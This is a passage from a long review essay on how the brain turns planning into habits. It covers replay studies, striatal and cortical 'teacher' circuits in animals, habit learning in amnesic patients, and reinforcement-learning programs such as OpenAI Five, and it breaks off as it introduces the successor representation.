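fMRI is too slow to show whether the brain runs through a sequence in a fraction of a second. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, is fast enough. Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020), in *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, used it to study 40 people who moved around a hidden grid of eight pictures, each worth a known number of points.

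Participants could make one move on some trials and two on others, and on five trials out of six the best first move depended on how many moves they had. From the picture of a face, for example, the best single move was left, but with two moves it was better to go right and then down. The researchers measured flexibility by how well people adjusted to the number of moves. More flexible people also coped better when the points changed or the pictures swapped places, and they drew more accurate maps of the grid afterwards.

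To detect replay, the researchers looked for moments when signs of one picture followed signs of another within 200 milliseconds. During the game, flexible people tended to replay the move they had just made, especially after a surprising outcome. Participants were less likely to repeat a move after replaying it this way. During the two-minute rests between blocks, by contrast, the less flexible people were, the more they replayed moves that they made often.

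We would expect this if replay at rest trains a stored policy and planning during the game provides flexibility. But inflexibility might instead cause the replay. People who rely on a few moves may replay them because they are familiar.

One rest period provides better evidence that people work out new choices in advance. Participants had just been taught new points for each picture but had not yet moved around the grid with them. During the rest, their brain activity showed signs of the moves they would later choose. They could not have learned these choices from reward, so they must have used some knowledge of the grid. Flexible and inflexible people showed these signs about equally, and only the replay of old preferences was associated with inflexibility.

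The results seem to conflict with those of Momennejad and colleagues, who found that replay at rest was associated with more change in behaviour. Eldar and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. People had several minutes to change a preference once in the thieves' game, but on the grid they had to adjust from one trial to the next, which makes a preference prepared in advance less useful.

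Their measure can also miss a great deal of replay. It subtracts backward sequences from forward ones, because slow changes in the signal would otherwise look like replay. If someone replays a move equally often in both directions, the two cancel out. The researchers found no replay just before choices, but suggest that such replay may vary too much in speed and direction for them to detect.

### Updating values when the outcome arrives

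A brain with a model can update its stored values without waiting for a rest. In the spaceship game, a planner who finds treasure on a rare flight switches ships. Someone who raised the other ship's stored value as soon as the treasure appeared, and later just picked the ship with the higher value, would make the same choice.

In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) tried to observe this kind of credit directly. They replaced the spaceships with coloured shapes. The colour determined where a choice usually led, while the shape had no effect, and the researchers told participants this. After each trial, participants rated how likely one of the shapes was to be rewarding. A planner with a correct model would rate all the shapes equally.

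The 26 people in the analysis rated a shape higher if they had received a reward the last time they chose it, a model-free influence of 8.8 points on a percentile scale. They also took into account how the reward had come about. A reward raised the rating more after a common transition than after a rare one, and ratings after a missing reward showed the opposite pattern. This model-based influence was 5.5 points. A prediction error calculated for the colour that would usually have led to the outcome fitted the ratings best, although other explanations fitted only slightly worse.

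The result suggests that a model can change stored values at the time of reward. But the rewards did not make people more likely to choose the same shape again, so these values apparently did not affect behaviour. People may also have reasoned consciously about earlier trials before giving their ratings. Doody and colleagues consider this unlikely, because on average more than five trials separated a choice from the rating of its shape.

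In a 2021 MEG experiment, Liu and colleagues found backward replay after a reward. This replay was associated with learning the value of paths that the person had not taken. An agent using the Q-learning rule cannot learn about an untaken path from real experience alone, so this learning required some kind of model. The association does not show that the replay caused the learning.

People can also use a model to work out what has already happened. Moran, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, had 40 people use objects to open rooms that might contain treasure. For example, a key might open the green and brown rooms, and a stove the green and blue ones. On every third trial, participants chose a pair of objects, and a ghost secretly used one of the two. If they chose the key and the stove and the green room opened first,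 they couldn't yet tell which object the ghost had used. If the brown room opened next, they could infer that it was the key.

The researchers then offered a choice between the key and another object that also opened the brown room. Treasure in that room should not affect a planner's choice, because both objects lead there. But finding treasure there made people 16 percentage points more likely to choose the object the ghost had used. For the object the ghost had rejected, the increase was nine points, even though that object did not open the room. Model-free learning therefore seems to have given credit to both objects, but more to the one the ghost had used.

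Treasure in the first room also benefited the object the ghost had used, even though nobody could have identified that object when the room opened. At least part of the learning must have happened after the second room revealed which object it was. Either model-free learning was delayed until then, or the brain revisited the trial in a Dyna-like way. These effects were small and only just significant. If they are real, a model can guide what the model-free system learns without comparing future actions.

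### Evidence for planning at the moment of choice

Another fMRI experiment found signs that people look ahead when they choose. Twenty people started each trial by choosing between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to pictures of body parts, and the other face and tool always led to scenes. If choosing a face led to a reward, a planner could use that to choose between the tools, but a simple model-free learner could not. People's choices showed signs of both planning and model-free learning.

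On a quarter of the trials, grey boxes replaced the second pair of pictures, so brain activity typical of scenes or body parts could not come from seeing them. People who chose more like planners showed more activity for the category they were about to reach. They also showed weaker model-free prediction errors in the putamen, a part of the striatum involved in habits. If the planner-like choices all came from stored values that a model had already trained, we would have no particular reason to expect this anticipatory activity.

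However, the experiment does not show that the anticipation produced the choice. The measure compared the chosen category with the unchosen one, and someone who has already decided may just expect the next picture. People could also have learned to associate the first picture with what follows, and so anticipate it without searching through alternatives. Even if people do plan at the moment of choice, they could also train during rest.

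The spaceship game is a less reliable measure of planning than its wide use suggests. It is a version of the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* to separate model-based from model-free choice. Kool and colleagues report that planning more did not bring more reward, either in people or in simulations, so participants had little financial reason to plan. Eldar and colleagues mention another criticism, that complicated model-free strategies can look like planning. Planning had a larger benefit in their own grid task, where simulated planners earned 93 per cent of the available points and the best model-free agent earned 80 per cent.

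The opposite mistake is also possible, since someone who plans carefully with a wrong model can look model-free. Doody and colleagues did not tell a second group of 21 people that colour was what mattered, and the group's choices showed no sign of planning with the correct model. Many of them had invented elaborate rules, for example that shapes with an odd number of sides were more rewarding. The model-based influence on the group's ratings also fell to 0.2 points, while the model-free influence was 16.7.

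## Does the striatum train the cortex, or the cortex the striatum?

The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that receive signals from the cortex and send signals back to its frontal part through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Either the striatum or the cortex could therefore train the other. Some researchers think the striatum learns first and then trains the cortex, while others think the cortex trains the striatum. Both ideas have experimental support, mostly from different tasks.

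### Striatal neurons that learn before prefrontal ones

Pasupathy and Miller (2005), in *Different time courses of learning-related activity in the prefrontal cortex and striatum*, recorded from both regions at once in two monkeys. Each day the monkeys had to learn by trial and error which of two new pictures meant "look left" and which meant "look right". A picture appeared for half a second, and after another second the monkey could move its eyes and earn juice. Once a monkey had learned both directions, the experimenters swapped them without warning. They did this three to eight times in each of 51 sessions.

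Just after a swap, the monkeys kept choosing the old directions and got almost every trial wrong. Their accuracy soon jumped to 50 per cent, but they needed about 20 correct trials with each picture to finish relearning. An animal that reasoned about the swap could have reversed both choices after one or two mistakes, so the monkeys probably did not deliberate much.

The researchers recorded 432 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and 279 in the caudate, a part of the striatum. More than a third in each region fired differently depending on where the monkey was about to look. This signal appeared shortly before the eye movement early in learning, but later it appeared around the time the monkey saw the picture. In the caudate, this shift was fastest at the fourth correct trial and complete by the sixth. In the prefrontal cortex, it was fastest at the seventh and complete by the twelfth, and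 it followed the monkeys' accuracy more closely than the caudate shift did.

Pasupathy and Miller suggest that the caudate may have trained the prefrontal cortex, but they also consider that the two regions may have learned separately. As with the rats in the plus-shaped maze, the order of learning fits both explanations, because one region could learn first just by learning faster. Suppose two independent learners get the same feedback, and on each correct trial one learns 40 per cent of what it has left to learn and the other 10 per cent. After four correct trials, the first has learned 87 per cent of the task and the second 34 per cent.

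### How the striatum could train the cortex

One argument that the striatum trains the cortex is based on the timing of dopamine. To strengthen only the synapses behind a correct response, dopamine has to arrive quickly and be gone before the next trial. The striatum has plenty of a protein that clears dopamine, but the frontal cortex has little. *Learning robust cortico-cortical associations with the basal ganglia* (Hélie, Ell and Ashby, 2014) mentions that one food pellet raises dopamine in a hungry rat's prefrontal cortex for about 30 minutes. A signal that slow would strengthen the synapses behind right and wrong responses alike.

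They therefore assume that the cortex learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, whether or not a reward follows. On its own, this rule would also strengthen mistakes. Ashby, Ennis and Spiering (2007), in *A neurobiological theory of automaticity in perceptual categorization*, propose that the striatum prevents this. Their model works as follows:

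1. A stimulus activates sensory cortex, which connects to premotor cortex, where the brain selects a response. One path is direct but weak at first. The other is longer and passes through the striatum.
2. Dopamine strengthens the striatal synapses that led to reward, so the longer path begins to activate the right premotor cells.
3. Those cells now fire soon after the sensory cells, and Hebbian learning strengthens the direct connection between them.
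4. With enough practice, the direct path can produce the response by itself.

The cortex here learns from the striatum's choices, much as a network can learn by copying a search's moves. If the striatum chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, the right cortical connection gets nine times as many chances to grow as the wrong one. *The formation of habits in the neocortex* (Topalidou, Kase and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar model in which the cortex learned from every choice, rewarded or not, and took over simply because most of the choices were good.

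Some of the model's predictions have held up. UCSB's *Automaticity*, a page by the laboratory behind the 2007 model, reports that people with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, have trouble learning new skills but perform automatic ones relatively normally. In 2010 Desmurget and Turner blocked the output of the basal ganglia to motor areas in monkeys, and the monkeys could still perform a well-practised sequence of movements fluently. *Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia* describes a similar experiment in which animals could still make familiar responses after the block but could not learn new ones.

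Other results seem to contradict the model. According to *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia*, inactivating the middle and rear of the putamen disrupted well-learned sequences, while inactivating the front of the striatum disrupted new ones. This suggests that control moves within the striatum instead of leaving it.

A disturbed signal from the basal ganglia may also do more harm than no signal. Mulcahy, Atwood and Kuznetsov (2020) found something like this when they simulated Huntington's disease in *Basal ganglia role in learning rewarded actions and executing previously learned choices*. The cortical connections in their model learned well, but abnormal output from the basal ganglia made the model switch choices at random.

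Their model of a healthy brain needed the basal ganglia again when the reward moved to the other option. The model took longer to learn the new choice than the first one, because the trained cortical connections still favoured the old choice.

### A teacher in the songbird brain

The strongest evidence that a basal ganglia circuit trains another pathway comes from songbirds. A young male zebra finch learns to copy an adult's song. One pathway in his brain produces the song, and a second, which passes through the basal ganglia, sends signals to the first. In 1984 Bottjer and colleagues found that damage to the output of the second pathway disrupted song learning in young birds but left adults' songs largely intact.

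Andalman and Fee (2009) trained finches to change the pitch of part of their song by playing a burst of noise whenever the pitch was too high or, in other cases, too low. The birds shifted their pitch within hours to avoid the noise. When the researchers silenced the output of the basal ganglia circuit, much of that day's improvement disappeared at once, because the circuit had been biasing the song and the motor pathway had not yet learned the change. By the next day, the motor pathway had learned part of the change, and the size of the earlier bias predicted how much it learned.

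Charlesworth and colleagues (2012) blocked the circuit's signals to the motor pathway while birds practised. The birds' pitch did not change during training, but it improved as soon as the block ended. The circuit had learned which variations avoided the noise while it could not influence the song.

These experiments are more informative than recordings alone because the researchers could turn off the teacher and test what the student had learned. But the circuit appears to learn by trial and error, and there is no sign that it compares possible songs before the bird sings.

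### Motor cortex as a tutor

In rats, the motor cortex can be the teacher. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice with a pause of about 700 milliseconds between presses. Each rat developed its own precise routine to fill the pause. When the researchers destroyed the motor cortex, the rats performed the same routines on their first day back. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never acquired such a routine. The researchers concluded that the motor cortex "tutors" lower brain regions during learning.

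Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, looked for the route by which this happens. Silencing the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum prevented rats from learning the skill but had no effect on rats that already knew it. Silencing the thalamic neurons that project to the striatum made trained rats fall back on ordinary lever pressing, and they could not relearn the task.

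*Time encoding migrates from prefrontal cortex to dorsal striatum during learning* found that the prefrontal cortex can also learn before the striatum, the reverse of the order in Pasupathy and Miller's monkeys. Rats had to learn how long to keep up a response. At first, prefrontal neurons tracked elapsed time better than striatal neurons did, but after learning the striatal neurons tracked it better. Inactivating the prefrontal cortex interfered with learning but not with the learned behaviour, while inactivating the striatum after learning impaired performance.

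Unlike recordings, lesions and inactivation can test whether an animal needs a region to learn or perform a skill. If the animal can still perform the skill after losing the region, something outside that region must be enough to produce it. But if the animal cannot learn the skill without the region, that does not prove the region was a teacher. It may have supplied information or varied movements that another region needed to teach itself.

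### How the cortex could hand over control

*Learning multiple variable-speed sequences in striatum via cortical tutoring* (Murray and Escola, 2017) models how the striatum could learn a sequence from the cortex. Striatal neurons inhibit one another, so in the model only one group is active at a time. During training, the cortex activates the groups in the right order. If one group fires with or just after another, the inhibition from the earlier group to the later one weakens, while inhibition of the silent groups strengthens. This rule is anti-Hebbian because firing together weakens the connection.

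After several repetitions, each group inhibits the next group in the sequence less than it inhibits the others. Inhibition from an active group also weakens temporarily with use, which lets the next group take over. The cortex then no longer has to supply the order, because a steady input is enough to run the whole sequence. A stronger input runs it faster.

*Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning* (Murray and Escola, 2020) presents a later model that explains why the thalamus becomes important. Each striatal neuron receives input from both the cortex and the thalamus. The cortical synapses change quickly to reduce errors or increase reward. The thalamic synapses change slowly by a Hebbian rule, so they strengthen whatever response the cortical input has already taught the neuron.

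For example, suppose the cortical input soon levels off at one unit towards the right response, while each repetition adds 0.1 units to the thalamic input. After 20 repetitions, the thalamus contributes two units, or two-thirds of the total. The behaviour has not changed since the cortex learned the response, but it would now survive without the cortical input. In the full model, extra practice also protects a response from being overwritten by later learning.

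The same mechanism can produce a habit. When Murray and Escola changed which response earned a reward, the model took longer to switch the more it had practised the old response, and after enough practice it never switched.

The transfer failed if both sets of synapses learned from reward. Presumably, once the cortical input reliably led to reward, little prediction error remained to train the thalamic input. The successful version resembles the simulation by Greenstreet and colleagues, in which a value-free learner learned the choices that a reward-driven learner made regularly.

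In Ashby's model the striatum trains the cortex, whereas in this one the cortex trains the striatum. In both, though, dopamine trains the synapses from the cortex to the striatum, and a slower Hebbian learner copies the result. That learner consists of connections within the cortex in Ashby's model, and of connections from the thalamus to the striatum in this one. "Cortex" and "striatum" are therefore rather coarse names for the teacher and the student.

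### Skills that keep needing the cortex

Later work has limited the scope of Kawai's result. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press three levers in a particular order. Six rats practised a single sequence until it was automatic. After losing their motor cortex, five regained their earlier performance within a few days. The sixth, which did not, had learned to reach the levers in an unusually contorted posture.

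Another seven rats followed lights showing which lever to press next, or repeated a sequence they had just followed. After the same damage, their success rate fell to about chance, one in 12. It had not recovered after a month of further training, although the rats could still press individual levers without difficulty.

These seven rats had also practised one fixed sequence in separate sessions, and before the damage to their motor cortex they performed it as well as the first group did. After the damage, they too lost the sequence. How automatic a skill looks is therefore a poor guide to which brain region controls it.

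Mizes and colleagues explain this with a network model in which only the cortex receives input from the lights. The striatum learns from the whole system's rewarded movements to predict each movement from the ones before it. This works if a press on the left lever is always followed by a press on the right one, but not if it is sometimes followed by a press on the centre one, because the previous movements are then not enough to determine the next. The model predicts that the conflict would disappear if the two tasks used different movements.

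*Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports another exception, in which animals that had learned to reach for a food pellet could neither start nor complete the reach when experimenters briefly silenced the cortex. This task requires the animal to aim at an object, whereas Kawai's depended on timing. The methods also differed. Suddenly silencing the cortex may disturb other regions, which would have time to recover after permanent damage like that in Kawai's experiment.

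### Slow training that produces a fast learner

The prefrontal cortex might learn quickly because dopamine has slowly trained it to do so. *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with a recurrent network, whose activity at one moment feeds into the next. The network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, and reinforcement learning slowly adjusted its connections over many related tasks. After the researchers froze those connections, the network could still learn new tasks because its activity kept track of what had happened so far.

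Suppose that in every task one of two levers gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. One reward from the left lever raises the probability that the left lever is the better one from 50 to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to 94 per cent. A network with experience of many such tasks can learn to prefer the left lever after one or two rewards, while a learner that had to change its connections in small steps would need many more.

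The network also learned a version of the spaceship game. It was trained using only model-free prediction errors, but with its connections frozen, it made choices like a planner's. Model-free training therefore produced a network that looks model-based, which is the opposite of distilling search into a cached response.

Such choices do not prove planning, either in human players or in the network. The network could have learned to switch after a reward that followed a rare transition, without working out the consequences of either choice. In Wang and colleagues' theory, a slow learner trains a fast one, whereas the fast-learning hippocampus trains the slow-learning neocortex.

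### Which teachers deliberate?

The direction of training seems to depend on the task, the species and the part of each region involved.

| Task | Region or circuit needed for learning | What produces the practised response |
|---|---|---|
| Song in finches | Basal ganglia circuit | Motor pathway |
| Familiar responses in monkeys | Basal ganglia | Probably cortex |
| Timed lever presses in rats | Motor cortex | Striatum, with input from the thalamus |
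| Learned response durations in rats | Prefrontal cortex | Striatum |
| Lever presses guided by changing lights in rats | Not tested before training | Motor cortex |

In rats, control of a fixed series of movements can pass to the striatum, because each movement is enough to predict the next. Control of responses to changing cues is more likely to stay in the cortex or move there. Birdsong does not fit this pattern, because it is a fixed sequence, yet a basal ganglia circuit teaches it to another pathway. Parts of the striatum can also have different roles. Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues (2007) found that rats needed the ventral striatum to learn a skill, while the dorsal striatum was important for performing it but not for learning.

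Training may run in both directions at once. In *The Enemy within*, Beeler, Petzinger and Jakowec (2013) point out that the striatum influences which cortical activity gets strengthened, and that the resulting changes in the cortex alter what the striatum receives and learns next.

None of these experiments shows that the teacher compared possible futures. The caudate learned new directions within a few trials, but it could have done so from reward alone. The motor cortex taught a skill that rats acquired over thousands of attempts. The prefrontal cortex is a better candidate for a deliberating teacher when someone applies an explicit rule. For example, a child first adds two numbers by counting, and with practice knows the answer without counting.

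Kovacs, Hélie and colleagues (2020), in *A Neurocomputational Theory of how Rule-Guided Behaviors Become Automatic*, propose that the prefrontal cortex trains a direct path from sensory to premotor cortex. While the prefrontal cortex applies a rule, it activates the right premotor cells, and Hebbian learning connects them to the sensory cells that respond to the stimulus. In monkeys that had used such rules for a year, premotor neurons signalled the rule about 100 milliseconds before prefrontal neurons did. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex no longer selected the rule, but it isn't evidence that the prefrontal cortex had trained the premotor cortex earlier.

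In these tasks, the rule itself may become automatic. Kovacs and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted images into categories over more than 12,000 trials. In every third session the categories changed, so that half the images required a different response. The change did not affect people who could sort the images by a simple rule. Other people had categories that could not be put into words and had to learn them by trial and error. They became slower and less accurate on the images whose responses had changed. Deliberate practice can therefore automate something more general than a response to each image, though following a rule requires less search than comparing the consequences of several actions.

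## Habits learned without a deliberating teacher: amnesia and direct reinforcement

Researchers can test whether a habit needs any teacher apart from reward by studying people with amnesia. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, leaves these people with little declarative memory, the conscious memory for facts and events. Someone who forgets each practice session can't carry a strategy to the next. If they still acquire a skill over many sessions, neither a remembered plan nor hippocampal replay is likely to have trained it.

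### Forecasting the weather

In the weather prediction task, a participant sees one, two or three of four patterned cards, predicts rain or sunshine, and then sees the outcome. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* gives the usual odds. One card goes with rain 75 per cent of the time, another goes with sunshine equally often, and each of the other two favours one outcome by only 57 to 43. Because the same cards can precede either outcome, remembering a single trial helps little. The task's designers assumed that people would learn the odds without being aware of them.

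Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, gave amnesic patients three probabilistic classification tasks. The patients improved from 50 to about 65 per cent correct, at the same rate as healthy people. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, then compared amnesic patients with people who had Parkinson's disease, which destroys neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine. The amnesic patients learned the task, which was to predict the weather, but remembered very little about the session, while the Parkinson's patients remembered the session but failed to learn the task.

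Each group failed where the other succeeded, a pattern psychologists call a double dissociation. If the prediction task were simply harder than the memory questions, that could explain the Parkinson's patients' results but not the other group's. The striatum therefore seems able to learn from feedback without declarative memory.

Shohamy (2009) points out that the amnesic patients fell behind healthy people later in training, and *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* reports that they performed normally for "at least" the first 50 trials.

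### Simple rules that score well

Participants can do well in this kind of task without learning all the odds. Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004), in *Cortico-striatal contributions to feedback-based learning*, used a version in which a toy figure, Mr Potato Head, wants either vanilla or chocolate ice cream. He wants vanilla on 80 per cent of the trials in which he has a hat, 60 per cent with a moustache, 40 per cent with glasses and 20 per cent with a bow tie. An answer counts as correct if it is the more likely flavour for that combination of features, even when he wants the other one. The frequencies of the combinations are enough to calculate how well different strategies would do.

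| Strategy | Flavours predicted | Answers scored as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Combine all four features perfectly | 83% | 100% |
| Look only at the hat | 80% | 90% |
| Learn the figures with one feature and guess the rest | 60% | 65% |

Anyone can state the hat rule and follow it deliberately. Even the third strategy scores about as well as the patients and healthy people did in the earlier study by Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, although that study used different odds. A score of 65 per cent is therefore weak evidence that someone has gradually learned the value of every card.

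Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, concluded that the weather task depends on explicit processes. Healthy older adults and people with Parkinson's disease both did poorly on it, but only the people with Parkinson's did poorly on a second task, which seemed to rely on implicit learning. This second kind of task, called information integration, may be better evidence for a separate habit system. According to *Asking the right questions*, it produces the same pattern as the weather task, with amnesic patients succeeding and people with basal ganglia diseases failing. The paper also warns that a patient's success shows only that the remaining system can do the task alone, so healthy people may do it differently.

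Shohamy and colleagues had some participants guess the flavour and receive feedback, while others watched 100 figures who were already holding their ice cream. The Parkinson's patients did worse than healthy people when they learned from feedback, but not when they learned by watching. The odds were the same in both versions, so the patients had trouble learning from the results of their own choices, not dealing with uncertain outcomes. After the researchers excluded people who scored below 60 per cent, only eight patients and ten healthy people remained in the feedback group.

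### Eight pairs of objects

In a task with eight arbitrary pairs of objects, one object in each pair is always correct. Participants cannot work out which one in advance, so they pick an object and find out whether the choice was right. Amnesic patients, including HM, had earlier learned little or nothing on this kind of task, and researchers concluded that people could not learn it by habit.

*Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (Bayley, Frascino and Squire, 2005) reports a much longer training study of two men, EP and GP, who had large medial temporal lesions and no apparent capacity for new declarative memories. Healthy people learn the eight pairs of objects within a few sessions of 40 trials. EP and GP needed more than 25 sessions, or over 1,000 trials, spread over many weeks. By the end they chose correctly far more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, yet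 at the start of each session neither could describe the task, the instructions or the objects.

The researchers then put all 16 objects on the table together and asked the men to sort the correct ones from the incorrect ones. The men's performance collapsed, but it recovered when the objects appeared in pairs again. Their knowledge was apparently tied to the situation where they learned it. This is a sign of a cached response, though changing the format does not test whether the response persists after the reward is devalued.

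Of the human experiments, this one comes closest to showing that reward and repetition are enough to form a habit. Hippocampal replay could have contributed little, and the patients would have forgotten any conscious strategy before the next session. Healthy people learn the pairs quickly because they remember which object was correct last time. That involves no search, so comparing them with the patients does not measure the benefit of deliberation.

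Some amnesic patients can learn from more complicated rewards. *Emotion-based learning* describes SL, a profoundly amnesic man who played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players must learn which packs of cards are profitable in the long run. Over three weeks SL did about as well as healthy people or better, even though the researchers changed the pattern of rewards between sessions. He could not recall the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. Other patients do worse at this task. *Probabilistic value learning in medial temporal lobe amnesia* (Palombo, Patt and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2019 experiment in which amnesic patients failed to learn which players were likely to win money.

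### Delays and complicated sequences

Timing may explain some of these differences. In a 2013 experiment on probabilistic learning, amnesic patients learned normally when feedback followed their choice immediately, but poorly when it came a few seconds later. People with Parkinson's disease showed the opposite pattern. The striatum may link a choice to its outcome only while some trace of the choice remains at the synapses, so a longer gap requires a memory of what the person chose. But *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* points out that the two kinds of learning share some mechanisms, and that electrical recordings from the scalp contain signs of reward prediction errors in both.

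This seriously limits what reward alone can train in an amnesic person, because the consequences of many actions outside the laboratory take more than a few seconds to arrive. The hippocampus could connect a choice to its later outcome by keeping a record of the choice, without comparing alternatives.

The structure of a skill also affects how well amnesic patients learn it. In one common test, a target appears repeatedly at one of four places on a screen, and people press the matching key. They get faster if the places follow a repeating order, even when they haven't noticed it. Miller, Kennard and colleagues (2024), in *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning*, review how amnesic patients do on this test. The patients learn normally if each place is enough to predict the next one. Results are mixed if the prediction requires the last two places,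 as when 4 then 1 is followed by 2, but 2 then 1 is followed by 3.

### Skills that do not improve overnight

A skill that is learned normally may not develop normally afterwards. Schapiro, Reid and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus is necessary for the consolidation of a task*, asked amnesic patients to type a sequence of five digits, such as 4-1-3-2-4, as fast as they could. The sequence stayed in view, so nobody had to remember it. Participants typed in 30-second trials, 12 on each of two consecutive days.

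Four patients and ten healthy people of similar age completed the experiment. By the end of the first day, both groups were typing an average of 16.3 correct sequences in 30 seconds. The table shows how each group's speed changed.

| Change in correct sequences | Amnesic patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| During the first day | +131% | +176% |
| From the end of day 1 to the start of day 2 | −13.6% | −0.05% |
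| From the end of day 1 to the second half of day 2 | −1.9% | +12.4% |

The difference on the first day was not statistically significant. The patients kept most of what they had learned until the second day but gained nothing overnight. Only the difference at the start of the second day was significant by itself, but an analysis of all the trials confirmed that the patients fell behind between the two days.

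Another four patients typed too slowly to be included. They were also slow at typing 1-2-3-4 as a warm-up, so Schapiro and colleagues attribute their slowness to a problem with movement rather than learning. The experiment did not separate the effect of sleep from the effect of time passing. In an earlier study, however, healthy older adults who stayed awake between training and test had results much like those of the amnesic patients, which suggests that hippocampal damage removes the benefit of sleep.

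In 2024 Mylonas and colleagues reported a similar problem within a training session. Patients improved about as much overall as healthy people, but the patients lost speed over each 30-second break and had to regain it when they resumed typing.

The hippocampus may learn the sequence alongside the striatum and replay it during sleep, or it may help reactivate a memory stored elsewhere. Either way, it seems to contribute to a skill that can be learned without it. It may not contribute to every such skill, since the mice that Thompson and colleagues trained without a hippocampus learned their sequence over many sessions as quickly as other mice. Schapiro and colleagues also mention that their patients may have relied on the striatum from the start, while healthy people relied more on the hippocampus.

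### Deliberation without lasting memory

Amnesic people can still think about what they are doing. The four patients who completed the typing experiment had average scores of 110 for verbal IQ and 108.5 for working memory, both slightly above the general average of 100, but only 64.5 for general memory. A patient like this could notice a promising rule during a session and follow it while they kept it in mind. This possibility is a particular problem for the weather task, where following one simple rule can work nearly as well as knowing all the odds.

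Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, found evidence of conscious knowledge in patients with hippocampal damage. In their version of the weather task, participants saw two shapes on a screen, and each arrangement always led to the same outcome. A participant who considered only one shape or position could get at most 75 per cent right. Over up to 350 trials, the four patients learned less well than six healthy people, but they did learn something. Their descriptions of the task afterwards matched the strategy that best explained their choices. Their remaining ability may therefore have come from surviving declarative memory rather than a habit system.

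A damaged hippocampus may also support some gradual learning. Sučević, Schapiro and Zeithamova (2023), in *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning*, simulated two pathways through the hippocampus. One quickly stored individual examples, and the other slowly learned what they had in common. The simulated hippocampus could learn the weather task without a striatum. If damage affects the fast pathway more than the slow one, a patient could forget individual trials but still learn what they have in common.

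These objections are weaker for EP and GP. Their lesions were large, they improved over many weeks, and they started each session without knowing that there was anything to remember. They may have thought about some of their choices, but they had no memory of past outcomes to guide them, except perhaps from the last few trials.

### Programs trained by reward alone

Engineers can rule out deliberation completely in a computer program by leaving out the search. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete in matches that usually last more than half an hour, and players see only part of the map. OpenAI trained the system's policy by reinforcement learning in games against itself. The policy had no tree search to imitate during training or to help it during play. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions,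 by two games to none.

OpenAI Five needed experience equivalent to about 45,000 years of play, gathered over ten months of training. Someone who has played for 20,000 hours has about 2.3 years of experience, so it had roughly 20,000 times as much. Its designers also gave it small rewards for useful events such as collecting gold, so it did not have to learn from victory and defeat alone.

The lack of search only partly explains why this learning takes so much experience. AlphaGo Zero's larger network learned from search and still needed 29 million games, which would take more than 3,000 years at an hour each. People also start a new game already knowing a lot about objects, goals and opponents. The Hex experiment, in which learning from search did better than learning from reward alone, is a fairer comparison because both methods started from the same network.

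A simple calculation shows why reward can be such a slow teacher. Suppose that one of two moves gives a 51 per cent chance of winning and the other 50 per cent. If a program tries each move in n games, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is about

√(0.5 / n)

n has to be 20,000 for the true difference of 0.01 to be twice this error, so the program needs 40,000 games to tell the moves apart with reasonable confidence. A search can compare them in one position by examining what follows each, if its model and value estimates are accurate enough. A learned value function reduces the number of games needed without search, because it can reflect an improvement in the position long before the game ends. OpenAI Five used one in training.

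A deliberating teacher is therefore not necessary for learning a cached policy, but it can greatly reduce the experience needed. It can also recommend actions that the student would almost never have tried, and supply new answers before the student has any experience of a change. The teacher can do these things only if it has a model from which the answer follows. The rules of Hex determine which moves win, so a program can find a good move by calculation. But nothing about two arbitrary objects determines which one an experimenter has chosen to reward, so any planner would have had to guess on the first trial, as EP and GP did.

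## What is stored: action tendencies, values or predictive maps

Practice seems to have left EP and GP with tendencies to pick certain objects in one setting. Other students store values, or a map of where their actions lead. The kind of store matters when the world changes, because each still works after some changes and fails after others.

### Two paths and two changes

Suppose an agent can start at state 1 or state 2. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which has a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which has a reward of 1. Later rewards count as much as immediate ones. After walking both paths until it has nothing more to learn, the agent prefers to start at state 1.

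An experimenter then swaps either the rewards, so that state 5 gives a reward of 1 and state 6 gives 10, or the transitions, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. Either way, the agent should now start at state 2. However, until the test, it experiences the change only on walks that begin at state 3 or 4, and it does not return to states 1 and 2.

An agent that stores only a tendency to start at state 1 will start there again, because what happened at states 3 and 4 does not affect this tendency. An agent with cached values learns that state 3 is now worth 1 and state 4 is worth 10. But states 1 and 2 keep their old values of 10 and 1, because the agent has not walked from them again. An agent with a full model can follow both paths to the end and get the right answer after either change.

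### The successor representation

The successor representation is between a cached value and a full model. For every pair of states, it stores a number M(s,s′), which is how many times the agent can expect to visit state s′ if it starts in state s, with later visits counting for less. The agent stores the reward R(s′) of each state separately and calculates values by combining the two:

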